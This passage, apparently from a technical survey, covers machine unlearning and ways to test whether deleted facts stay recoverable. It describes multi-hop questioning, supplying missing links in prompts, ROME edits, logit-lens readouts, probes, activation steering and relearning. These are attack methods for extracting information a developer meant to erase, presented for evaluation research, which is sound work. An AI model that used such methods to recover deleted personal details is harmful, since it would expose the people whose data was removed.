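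Wei and colleagues checked the judge on 50 targets. They found no case in which it relied on outside knowledge, and its scores correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. The students sometimes missed connections among 50 to 100 facts, and the judge sometimes missed chains that the students found.

### Whether the model can make the deduction

Both tests so far count a fact as recoverable if somebody else can work it out from what remains, even if the model itself cannot. Other researchers therefore ask the model multi-hop questions, which take several steps to answer.

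In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) built such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used only direct questions to train the models to forget, and kept the other forms for testing. Their score rises towards 1 as a model stops giving the correct answer. After NPO, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.635 on direct questions, 0.406 on multi-hop questions and 0.209 on reversed questions, such as asking for a country given its capital.

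Their own method, NEDS, combines NPO with training that preserves up to ten related facts. It scored 1.000 on both the direct and the multi-hop questions. NEDS may still fall short of the standard of deep unlearning, though. If the preserved facts include premises that imply the forgotten one, a user can ask for them one at a time and deduce it themselves.

Most multi-hop benchmarks use simple chains of facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added five other forms of reasoning and tested six unlearning methods on three models. Its score, called forget quality, is 100 × (1 − accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before). The score is 100 if the model no longer gets anything right and 0 if its accuracy is unchanged. It is unrelated to the TOFU score of the same name.

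The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and illustrates each form with invented questions about Ana Velde. Attention shifting trains the model to attend less to the important words in the forget set.

| Form of reasoning | Example | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Where was Ana Velde born? | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain | In which country is the city where she was born? | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 | −16.3 |
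| Rule applied to a case | A prize is open to anyone born in Tartu. Can she enter? | 76.7 | 63.0 | 52.7 | −54.8 |
| Another name for the same person | Where was Mart Velde's twin sister born? | 69.1 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 61.5 |
| Two conditions at once | Which novelist was born in Tartu and has a twin called Mart? | 74.7 | 44.3 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| Elimination | She was born in one of Estonia's three largest cities, but not Tallinn or Narva. Which one? | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 71.0 |
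| Ruling out a premise | Everyone born in Tallinn was born on the coast. Could she have been born there? | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 | −43.9 |

A developer who tested only direct questions and chains would conclude that task vectors had removed around 60% of the model's ability to answer, but the figure was under 28% on elimination questions, which rule out a premise. Elimination was among the hardest forms of question to suppress on all three models for gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors.

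Some of this may come from the questions. Anyone who can name Estonia's three largest cities can answer the elimination example without any information about Ana. Qian and colleagues also give the example of a question that must ask which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship on without mentioning France. A model that never learned his nationality might guess "Europe" from his name, so the scores need to be compared with a baseline of best guesses, just as they do for ordinary questions.

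The negative scores mean that the model became more accurate after unlearning. Attention shifting is very unlikely to have taught it the facts it was supposed to lose, so it more likely changed how the model answers questions. Poor reasoning can have the opposite effect and make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. In one of Qian and colleagues' comparisons, the method that produced the most forgetting also roughly halved the model's performance on general reasoning tasks. Such a model may fail a multi-hop question because it can no longer combine two facts.

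These questions also test something slightly different from deep unlearning. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* distinguishes between reasoning forwards from a fact to its consequences and reasoning backwards to the premises that could restore it. A model may be using the forgotten fact when it says Ana was born in Estonia, whereas naming Mart's birthplace gives someone a premise they need to reconstruct that fact.

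A model that has stopped giving a fact in direct answers may also still use it when reasoning. *ShadowBench* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model forget Elon Musk. Word overlap with the original answers fell sharply after one pass through the training data, but the model kept naming Musk when it reasoned from indirect clues. It stopped only when further training had damaged its general abilities.

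To find out whether the names mattered, the researchers took 50 questions of this kind that a model had answered correctly and had it answer them again without mentioning the person in its reasoning. Accuracy fell to 63%. The name was probably useful in many of the cases the model then got wrong, though the instruction may also have made the task harder.

Sometimes a model puts the clues together during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes models that were trained on scattered clues about an unnamed city and could then identify it as Paris without writing out any reasoning. If that happened with the clues about Ana, a retrained model could answer "Tartu" directly, even though no document in its training data gave her birthplace. The effect was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to infer more complicated things.

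### Removing the supporting facts

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* proposes a method for breaking these connections. The software searches for chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object. It prompts the model to list associations with each person or thing, and also reads possible names from the activations in the model's middle layers, since a chain may include something missing from the model's answers. Another language model then discards chains that do not support the target. Finally, the software selects which links to remove.

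The simplest option is to make the model forget every supporting fact. The proposed alternative is to remove only a minimum cut, which is the set of links that breaks every chain with the lowest total confidence from the model. If a model is 90% confident that Mart was born in Tartu and 60% confident that he is Ana's twin, the software removes the twin link.

A minimum cut is much easier to compute than a minimal deep unlearning set because every chain runs between the same two ends, but the method doesn't cover reasoning without such a chain, like elimination. Confidence is also a rough measure of how much a fact matters, since Mart may care more about having a sister than about his birthplace.

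The researchers tested this on two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, with 100 facts about characters in the *Harry Potter* books. They defined the strength of each chain as the strength of its weakest link, and measured the average share of that strength that unlearning removed. The table shows the results for NPO with training on the retain set. "Neighbours" is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

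| Facts the model was trained to forget | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: neighbours | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Target and every supporting fact found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

For Qwen, removing only the minimum cut had most of the effect of removing all the supporting facts and did much less damage. For Gemma, it left about 40% of the chains' strength in place. The difference in damage was starkest with plain gradient ascent on Gemma, where removing all the supporting facts changed every answer about neighbouring facts and reduced a reasoning score from 0.814 to 0. With the minimum cut, the reasoning score was 0.698.

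The software can cut only the chains it finds. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid chains, while a search guided by a database of facts from the books found 2,794. It found at least one chain for 93% of the targets, but a single missed chain can be enough to recover a fact. The method also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the software missed more of the chains for the extra targets.

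### Facts supplied by the user

A user can also supply a missing link in the prompt. If the developer has removed the fact that Ana and Mart Velde are twins, someone who knows it can write, "Ana Velde is Mart Velde's twin. Where was she probably born?" The model still has Mart's birthplace and can answer "Tartu".

A prompt can supply information that a model has lost or never had, and the model then behaves as if it had the information all along. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues call this ununlearning (*UnUnlearning*, 2024). It works because language models can use new facts and definitions in a prompt without further training.

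In one example, a developer does not want a model to reason about tigers. The model has basic concepts, including "big", "striped" and "gallops", and its other concepts are built from these. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes "tiger" perfectly. A user then describes a big striped cat, gives it any name and asks questions about it, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" would make this harder, but the model would also lose its concept of a zebra.

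Retraining does not help, because a model that never encountered the word "tiger" can learn it from the prompt too. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that to keep a model from using certain knowledge, developers also need to filter its inputs and outputs. Their main concern is dangerous instructions, which a later section covers, and they explicitly do not address unlearning for privacy.

For a case like Ana's, the definition of deep unlearning needs another term. If P is the set of facts in the prompt, the target is recoverable when

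k ∈ Ω((K∖U) ∪ P, R)

Without a limit on P, no model can pass, because the prompt could include the target. A user learns nothing from the model's parameters by pasting in an interview that gives Ana's birthplace and asking the model to find it. But a user who tells the model only that Ana and Mart are twins does learn something from the parameters, because the model supplies Mart's birthplace. A tester therefore has to decide what a user could plausibly know already.

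This also affects which facts to remove. If many readers know that Ana and Mart are twins, removing that link achieves little, even if that deletion loses the least information. Removing Mart's birthplace would protect Ana better, but the model would lose a fact about Mart.

Developers may also want a model to use forgotten information when a user supplies it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats this as an ability that unlearning should preserve, and shows that current methods often suppress it, even when the prompt contains the correct answer. For example, Ana's publisher could reasonably complain if it pasted in a biography and the model could no longer summarise it. The paper also describes modified versions of several methods that preserve this ability and forget about as well as the originals. A model trained with one of these versions would answer the question about Mart's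 twin more readily.

### Inferring a person's details from similar people

Some inferences need no facts about the person beyond what the user provides. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the data of many similar people. A user then enters the person's address and demographic details, which may be public, and asks about their health. The model combines these details with patterns it learned from the other people's data and reveals sensitive health information.

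Suppose the person is a man called Peeter who worked in a quarry, and that the training data cover 50 of his former colleagues, 40 of whom developed a lung disease. A model with none of Peeter's records might reasonably put the chance that he has the disease at 80%. If only 5% of men his age have it, an insurer would learn a great deal from that estimate.

The developer has nothing left to delete from Peeter's own records. To bring the estimate down to 5%, the developer would have to remove his colleagues' records or the link between quarry work and the disease, which doctors and other quarry workers may need. Deep unlearning doesn't address this either, because an 80% probability is not a deduction. The estimate could still count as a serious leak under a looser test like Wei and colleagues'.

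The guess can hurt Peeter even if he is healthy. His complaint is then about how people use the model's answers, and a rule against insurers relying on such guesses would probably help him more than any change to the model's parameters.

### What to give up for one fact

Taken literally, deep unlearning requires a model to lose facts that are true, harmless and often about someone else. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains two other facts: Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit, and volcanic activity forms craters. To meet the standard, the model would have to lose at least one of those facts too.

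The case for accepting the loss of other information is strongest when the conclusion itself is dangerous. If a model could help a violent man find his former wife's new address, she would be in danger even if he had to ask two questions instead of one. The loss may also be small. If the only remaining clue is the name of her new employer in an old newsletter, other users would lose almost nothing by its removal, but a developer who tests the model only with direct questions would miss it.

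There are several reasons not to make this the general definition of forgetting. Other people have an interest in the supporting facts, and Mart has not asked for his birthplace to be removed. Each new request can also remove more facts that other users need. Much of the supporting information is public, so a determined user can supply it after the model has lost it.

It is also hard to verify that a model meets this standard. One chain of reasoning that leads to a fact is enough to show that the fact is still recoverable. Showing that no chain exists would require a complete list of what the model retains and of the rules people might apply, and nobody has either for a large model. A pass means only that the tester found no chain with the rules and searches they used.

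For Ana Velde, a reasonable compromise would be to remove her birthplace and test whether the model mentions her connection with Mart unprompted, while leaving his biography unchanged. A reader who already knows they are twins could still look up his birthplace and infer hers. If that would put Ana in danger, the developer would have a good reason to ask Mart whether his birthplace could be removed too.

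## Removing the association inside the network

A model that never outputs "Tartu" may still link Ana Velde's name to the city in its layers, and anyone who downloads the model can look for that link. Researchers have developed ways to find such links, overwrite them and check what is left.

They describe a fact with the same three parts as in the previous section: a subject (s), here Ana Velde; a relation (r), here birthplace; and an object (o), here Tartu. The association is whatever the network has learned that takes it from the subject and relation to the object.

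### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the prompt, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer makes two additions to a token's hidden state. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other comes from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

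Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing to find which hidden states matter most when a model recalls a fact. The tester runs the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the tester gives the model "Ana Velde was born in" and saves every hidden state. Suppose "Tartu" gets a probability of 60%.
2. In the corrupted run, the tester adds random noise to the numbers for "Ana Velde" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell whom the prompt is about, and "Tartu" falls to 5%.
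3. In the restored run, the tester adds the same noise but puts back one saved state, at one token and one layer. If "Tartu" rises to 35%, that state has an indirect effect of 30 percentage points.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where the fact passes through the network. Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts for OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs contributed much more than attention at this position.

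Meng and colleagues suggest that when MLPs in the middle layers receive an encoding of the subject, they output properties the model associates with it. Attention in later layers then copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

Causal tracing works only on facts the model still produces. If "Tartu" has almost no probability even in the clean run, there is nothing to restore. The method can help a developer decide where to edit, but it can't show whether the edit removed everything.

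### Overwriting the association

To test their account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats one weight matrix, W, in a middle-layer MLP as a lookup table. The key is a vector k that encodes the subject, and the value is the product Wk, which contains the information this layer adds about the subject. To change a fact, ROME finds a new value, v, and a new matrix, W′, such that W′k = v.

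To find Ana Velde's key, the developer runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end with her name, and averages the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. An optimisation program then searches for a value that makes the model complete "Ana Velde was born in" with a different city, such as Tallinn. The program also tries to keep the model's predictions for "Ana Velde is a" unchanged, so that the model still treats her as a novelist. The edit is

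W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C<sup>−1</sup>k)<sup>T</sup> ÷ ((C<sup>−1</sup>k)<sup>T</sup>k)

The difference v − Wk is the correction needed in the layer's output. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how the numbers in ordinary keys vary together, and T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v.

The formula also gives the effect on every other subject. If another subject has the key j, its value changes by s(v − Wk), where

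s = (C<sup>−1</sup>k)<sup>T</sup>j ÷ ((C<sup>−1</sup>k)<sup>T</sup>k)

If s is 0.02 for another novelist, the edit adds 2% of Ana's correction to that novelist's value. Including C keeps these side effects small across the keys that normally occur in the model.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by inserting 2,000 false facts one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose correct answer was the original one, that answer was more probable than the false one in 83.0% of cases before the edits and 78.9% afterwards.

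These scores measure replacement, which is easier than forgetting. The new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, so the network may still contain the old one.

A successful edit also doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a network with a different design, and notes that any linear transformation can be treated as a lookup table of this kind. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between locating facts by their causal effects and editing them. A large enough correction in one layer may outweigh what the other layers still contribute.

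The edit can leave evidence. It adds a rank-one matrix, which is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this structure can reveal which layer someone edited, and that the edited matrix can help identify which relation they changed. Someone who inspected the parameters might therefore learn that a developer had changed a person's birthplace.

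### Where one fact ends

An edit to one fact can change a model's output about other facts. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give Pierre Curie's field as medicine, it generated text saying that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. A model edited to give Tallinn as Ana Velde's birthplace might likewise generate made-up details of a childhood there. That would be a good result for a developer correcting an error, but Ana asked for the model to forget her birthplace, and the edited model outputs a false one instead.

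An edit can also change too little. ROME uses a key for Ana's name, but in the question "Which author was born in Tartu?" the subject is Tartu, which has a different key. If s is close to 0 for that key, the edit hardly affects the answer.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, explaining that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. They give this as an example and do not measure how often it happens. The results from Dahal and colleagues in the previous section also suggest separate storage, since NPO suppressed answers to direct questions much more than answers to reversed ones. This evidence is weaker because a model may answer a reversed question from other facts.

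If the two directions are separate, a model may also have learned only one of them. Suppose every page about Ana in the training data gives her name before it mentions Tartu. The model might answer "Where was Ana Velde born?" correctly but never name her when a user asks about authors from Tartu. A tester who asked the reversed question only after unlearning would wrongly conclude that the edit caused this failure. Testers should ask both questions before and after unlearning.

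The reversed direction is also harder to edit. Many authors come from Tartu, and the developer wants to remove one name from the list without changing the others, but ROME is designed to install a single new answer. The key for Tartu also affects answers to other questions about the city. A pen name, or a description that identifies her by her first novel, could also lead to her birthplace through a separate key.

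### Reading the answer from the middle layers

The output embeddings turn a model's final hidden state into a score for each token. Applying them to the hidden state from any earlier layer, a method called the logit lens, shows roughly which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used it to look for facts that an edit was supposed to have deleted. They took 587 facts that GPT-J could recall, each with a one-token answer, and used ROME to make the model output the word "dummy" instead. The edits nearly always worked on the original prompt. They then collected up to 20 candidate answers from the middle layers and counted a fact as recovered if the true answer was among them.

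One version of the attack collected the most probable tokens at each chosen layer. Another collected the tokens whose probability rose or fell most between consecutive layers, because a deleted answer often became likely in the middle of the network and then disappeared. The second version recovered 38% of the facts, or 18% with only one guess. A different attack reworded the prompt and sampled answers. It needed no access to the hidden states and recovered 29%.

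Patil and colleagues allow 20 guesses because a thief could try 20 passwords and a harasser could write to 20 possible email addresses. In Ana Velde's case, 20 guesses is too many. A model that was never taught the fact but knows she is Estonian would probably put Tartu among its first 20 guesses, so finding it there would prove little.

Installing a false answer did not reliably hide the true one. On the same dataset, the middle-layer readouts found the true answer more than 99% of the time after such an edit. On a second dataset, one readout found it 21% of the time and the other 45%.

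The researchers then changed the edit so that it also flattened the probabilities in the middle layers. This reduced the stronger readout's success rate from 38% to 2.4%, but rewording the prompt still recovered 28% of the facts. The edit had removed the trace that one test detected but left the information accessible by another route. A model that was never taught the facts might guess more than 2.4% of them correctly, in which case the low rate is a sign of tampering.

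These 2023 experiments edited single facts in older models, so their percentages are weak evidence about current unlearning methods. They still show that checking only the final answer can miss retained information, because a model could correctly answer "dummy" while "Spain" was still readable a few layers earlier.

The result of a readout also depends on which layer is read. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* describes a method that recognises questions about forgotten material and rotates the hidden states about a quarter of the way through the network. On TOFU's two-author task, it reached a forget quality of 0.77 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.92 with a 3-billion-parameter one, both far above the threshold of 0.05. But the method doesn't change the parameters, so a tester who read the layers before the rotation would find the same hidden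 states as in the original model.

### Probing image classifiers that have forgotten a class

The logit lens finds information only if the model's output embeddings can already decode it. A probe can find information in other forms because the tester trains it. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results for each possible answer, then picks the answer with the highest total.

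Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, probed image classifiers after unlearning. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, then applied seven methods for making it forget one class. They also trained ten networks from scratch without that class. For the probe, they froze each network and trained a new linear final layer on all ten classes, with correct labels for the forgotten class too.

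All five methods in the table had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% before the researchers added the probe. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the original network's advantage over the never-taught one that remained after unlearning.

| Network | Probe accuracy, forgotten class | Probe accuracy, other classes | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98% | 100% |
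| Never taught | 45.1% | 98% | 0% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 98% | 2% |
| UNSIR | 54.2% | 24% | 17% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 97% | 47% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 97% | 56% |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 98% | 72% |

Judged only by their own answers for the forgotten class, all five networks would have seemed successful. After POUR-P, however, a linear probe could still find most of what distinguished the original network from a never-taught one. UNSIR came fairly close to the never-taught network, but mainly by damaging the network's representation of everything else, and as a result its own answers were right for only 28% of images from the other classes.

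The never-taught network had learned nothing from the missing class, but the features it had learned from the other nine were enough for the probe to recognise 45.1% of the images. Random guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. Someone who compared SCRUB's 46.0% with that 10%, rather than with the 45.1%, would wrongly conclude that the SCRUB network had kept a great deal.

These figures show that testing a network's answers and testing its activations can give different results. They do not predict how often that happens with a single fact in a language model, because forgetting a whole class of images is a much larger task than forgetting one person's birthplace.

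### Looking for a pattern of knowledge in language models

Yong and colleagues could train ten never-taught networks because their networks were small. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such networks in *The Geometry of Ignorance*. They assume that if a model knows about something, different questions about it will shift its hidden states in a similar direction.

To measure this for Ana Velde, a tester would write many questions about her and make a copy of each with an invented name in place of hers. For each pair, the tester subtracts the average hidden state for the copy from the average hidden state for the original. This removes most of the effect of the wording and leaves the effect of the name. The model probably has a settled representation of Ana if the resulting vectors point the same way, and probably has none if they scatter. One measure of the scatter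 is the average squared distance between the vectors after each is scaled to length 1. It is 0 when they all point the same way and 2 when they are all at right angles to each other.

Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about *Harry Potter* with 100 about the invented authors in TOFU, using ten models that had never been trained on TOFU. The vectors for *Harry Potter* were more tightly clustered in all ten, but the size of the difference is unclear. For one measure, the main results show a difference of 21.5 standard deviations, while a fresh extraction reported in the appendix shows 0.49, which is not statistically significant.

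The two sets of questions also differ in how many names they involve, which confounds the comparison. The *Harry Potter* questions share a small cast of characters, so the same few names change repeatedly. The TOFU questions were a random sample covering dozens of authors, so the names differ from one question to the next. The vectors might scatter for that reason alone, even in a model that had learned the facts about every author well. A better control would use 100 questions about one invented author.

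The comparison before and after unlearning avoids this problem because it uses the same questions both times. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap between a Llama model's answers and the forgotten text to zero but left the clustering almost unchanged. RMU, which acts directly on activations, changed the clustering more but did not erase it.

Across 44 or 45 unlearned models, information was harder to recover with examples in the prompt when the vectors were more scattered (a correlation of −0.51). But two other attacks worked better when related measures of dispersion were higher (correlations of 0.45 and 0.48). One searches for a string of tokens that draws out the answer, and the other changes the activations directly. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a dispersed representation may offer these attacks more directions to exploit, but they have not tested this.

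The method also concerns a subject as a whole, so a model that had lost Ana's birthplace but still knew her novels would show a tight cluster, as it should.

### When the probe does the work

A probe learns from labels the tester supplies, so its success may reflect what it learned from them rather than what the network held. Suppose a tester collects 20 sentences about each of 200 novelists, trains a probe to output their birthplaces from half the sentences, and tests it on the other half. The probe could learn to recognise each novelist and memorise the right city. It would then output "Tartu" for Ana Velde because the training labels included that answer.

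A control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself. The tester assigns each novelist a random city, uses that city in all of the novelist's sentences, and trains an identical probe on these false labels. The network has never encountered the random pairs, so the probe must have memorised any it gets right. If the probe scores 90% on the real birthplaces and 85% on the random ones, its high score on the real ones comes mostly from memorisation. The five-point difference is called the probe's selectivity.

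A simpler precaution is to keep Ana out of the probe's training data. A probe trained only on other novelists can't have memorised her birthplace, but it can still guess it. If the network represents her as Estonian and most of the Estonians in the training data come from Tartu, the probe will predict Tartu. The tester needs a never-taught model to find out how often that would happen.

*Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) shows that a probe can be misleading without that comparison. Earlier studies, such as *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), had measured forgetting as the drop in a probe's accuracy after further training, and the drop often looked small.

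Hess and colleagues trained an image classifier on 19 tasks in a row, each with five classes. They then trained another on the same sequence with one task left out, and probed both networks on the missing task. The value of having been trained on task j, measured after task i, is

EXC<sub>i,j</sub> = LP<sub>i,j</sub>(trained on every task) − LP<sub>i,j</sub>(trained on every task except j)

where LP is the accuracy of the linear probe. As training on later tasks continued, this difference shrank almost to zero. A network that had never been trained on the task gave the probe nearly as much to work with. What looked like a surviving memory was mostly general visual knowledge that the other tasks could supply.

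In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) acknowledge van de Ven's caution. They answer it partly by replacing a network's final layer with a new one trained on the old task, which restored much of the lost accuracy. But a new linear layer trained on a frozen network is a linear probe, so the same objection applies. Comparing the result with that of a network never trained on the old task would have been a better check.

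Even with good controls, finding information with a probe does not show that the model can use it. Meng and colleagues make this criticism of probes in general, and Yong and colleagues give a proof that illustrates it. Some combinations of activations have no effect on the output of a network's final layer. Adding one of these to the activations for every forgotten image lets a linear probe pick out those images, but the network's answers stay exactly the same because the final layer cannot use the added information.

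A tester can check whether a model can use the information by changing its activations and seeing what it outputs. Peleg and colleagues describe an attack that takes the difference between the hidden states for a question with the real name and one with an invented name, then adds that difference back while the model runs. If this made the model answer "Tartu", the later layers could evidently use what remained. The tester should not build the added vector from the word "Tartu", since that could put the answer into any model.

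This objection matters less if a stranger could use the probe to learn Ana's birthplace. A stranger could do so if a probe trained only on other people can read her birthplace from a downloaded model more reliably than from a model that was never taught it. It would then make little difference to Ana whether the model ever uses the information. A probe that works only after someone supplies her birthplace would not reveal it to a stranger.

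### What a failed probe leaves open

A linear probe can miss information that the network holds in another form. Suppose two activations, each either +1 or −1, have the same sign for novelists from Tartu and opposite signs for everyone else. Multiplying them gives +1 for the Tartu novelists and −1 for everyone else, but no weighted sum of them can separate the two groups. If the four combinations of signs are equally common, a linear probe classifies at most three quarters of people correctly.

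A larger probe could learn to multiply the two activations, but it could also memorise more of the tester's labels, so it needs stricter controls. A tester who reports only a linear probe may miss hidden information, while a larger probe reported alone may find information that the probe itself supplied.

SCRUB shows why a linear probe should not be the only test. Its probe accuracy was almost the same as the never-taught network's, so Yong and colleagues also compared the activations with a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

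CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XX<sup>T</sup>, YY<sup>T</sup>⟩ ÷ (‖XX<sup>T</sup>‖ ‖YY<sup>T</sup>‖)

Each row of X holds one network's activations for an image, and the same row of Y holds the other network's. XX<sup>T</sup> is a table of how similar the first network's activations are for every pair of images, and YY<sup>T</sup> is the same table for the second network. The angle brackets multiply the matching entries of the two tables and add up the results, and the double bars give the overall magnitude of each table's entries. CKA is 1 when the two tables have the same pattern. It compares relationships between images, so it works even though two separately trained networks arrange their activations differently.

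For images of the forgotten class, pairs of networks never trained on that class typically scored between 0.78 and 0.84. SCRUB scored 0.52 against such networks, lower than the original network's 0.58, so by this measure it had moved the network further from one that never saw the class. POUR-P, which did worst on the probe, did better here, at 0.63.

The two tests therefore rank these methods in opposite orders. The CKA result shows that a network can match a never-taught one on a linear probe and still differ from it in ways that the probe misses. Yong and colleagues treat their own comparison as one-sided for a similar reason, so they count a score outside the normal range as evidence of a difference but do not treat a normal score as proof that the network has forgotten. CKA does not show that SCRUB left any information about the forgotten class, because damage can also make activations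 unusual.

Probes also measure only the activations that a tester's prompts produce. A probe might detect the association between Ana Velde and Tartu only when the prompt mentions her first novel or her school, and not when it contains her name alone. A tester can try more prompts and more layers, or train a copy of the model a little further and see whether the fact returns. The result of this further training can contradict the probe's result.

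## How quickly the information comes back with further training

In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published a study of his own memory. He had learned lists of nonsense syllables, let time pass and learned them again. Relearning a list usually took less work, even when he could recall very little of it. He used this reduction in work, known as savings, to measure what he had retained.

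A tester can do the same with a model by training it on the forgotten material and counting the steps it needs. If the material took L training steps the first time and R steps the second,

Savings = (L − R) ÷ L

A model that needed 1,000 steps from the start and 200 to relearn has a saving of 80%.

That figure can overstate what the model retained. During the first 1,000 steps, the model may also have been learning to read English, or what a birthplace is. Suppose a never-taught model, which has had all the other training, learns Ana Velde's birthplace in 250 steps. General skill then accounts for 750 of the 800 steps saved, and only 50 can come from anything the first model retained about Ana. Using the never-taught model's 250 steps as L gives a saving of 20%.

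### Relearning after ordinary training

Researchers first looked for savings in models that had forgotten by accident. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on five classes of small photographs and then on five others. In one network, accuracy on the first five classes fell from 86.9% to 47.5%. Training a new linear readout on activations from throughout the network raised accuracy to 80.2%, while the same kind of readout on an untrained network reached 44.7%. The network had changed most in the layers nearest the output and barely at all in those nearest the input.

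The researchers also went back to training on the first five classes. Accuracy recovered quickly, and in one type of network it rose above that of a network trained only on those classes the whole time. Training on the other photographs had evidently taught the network something useful about images in general, so its quick recovery was due partly to memory and partly to this new learning. Trivedi and Melwani saw a similar effect. A readout from an early layer of their network was slightly more accurate on the first task after nine further tasks (66.7%) than before them (64.5%), an improvement that retention alone can't explain.

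In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used speech-recognition networks as a stand-in for children adopted from abroad, who lose their first language but can later relearn its sounds faster than other people. The researchers trained the networks on German and then switched them abruptly to French. After 4,000 updates, accuracy on German was 25.9%, even with the original German decoder (the part that turns sounds into words) put back. Accuracy on scrambled input was 25.4%.

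The researchers then trained the networks on German again and counted the updates needed to reach 70% accuracy. The networks needed 14.3% fewer updates than networks that had only ever learned French, and 12.8% fewer than networks that had switched from English to French. These figures imply that learning English first saved less than 2%, so nearly all of the advantage came from the earlier German training. The advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced the networks' earliest layers with those of a French-only network.

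The saving is real but small. Comparing these networks with untrained ones would have shown a much larger saving, most of it unrelated to German.

### Facts that return without being taught again

Sometimes a model recovers a fact without seeing it again. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) studies spurious forgetting, the name Zheng and colleagues gave in 2025 to a loss of performance that a little training on a few old examples can undo because the knowledge was still there.

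Palit and colleagues taught a transformer the hometowns, employers and other details of two groups of invented people. Group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers, and group B's from the other half. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly returned as the training went on, even though nobody in group A reappeared in the training data. It later declined slowly.

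A simplified model explains the collapse. As in the account of editing in the previous section, each fact has a key, which here combines a part common to all facts with a part of its own:

key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × own part

Training on a new fact changes the network's response to every similar key. The new answers all lie in the same half, so the updates shift the hidden states for all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α.

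Suppose a developer trains a model on biographies of people who were all born in Brazil. The model now favours Brazilian cities for every birthplace question, and it ranks "Recife" above "Tartu" for Ana Velde. It may still rank "Tartu" well above "Tallinn" and "Narva", in which case it retains what distinguished Ana from other Estonians. Once the model has learned each Brazilian's birthplace, the general preference for Brazilian cities interferes with its answers, so further training reduces that preference. The slow decline in recall afterwards comes from changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and do not reverse.

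To test this on an ordinary language model, Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked old ones that it had answered correctly. When the new facts concerned invented people with random attributes, recall of the old facts fell and then recovered. When they concerned real products and their manufacturers, it never recovered. The researchers then edited the parameters. Any change ΔW to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple changes, from largest to smallest:

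ΔW = σ<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

Subtracting the first term from every matrix in the transformer's layers restored most of the old facts in both cases, while subtracting a random change of the same size had no effect. The edit contains none of the old answers, so the model must still have held them. This is better evidence of this than fast relearning because it involves no teaching, but the experiment covers only one pretrained model.

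### How long hidden knowledge lasts

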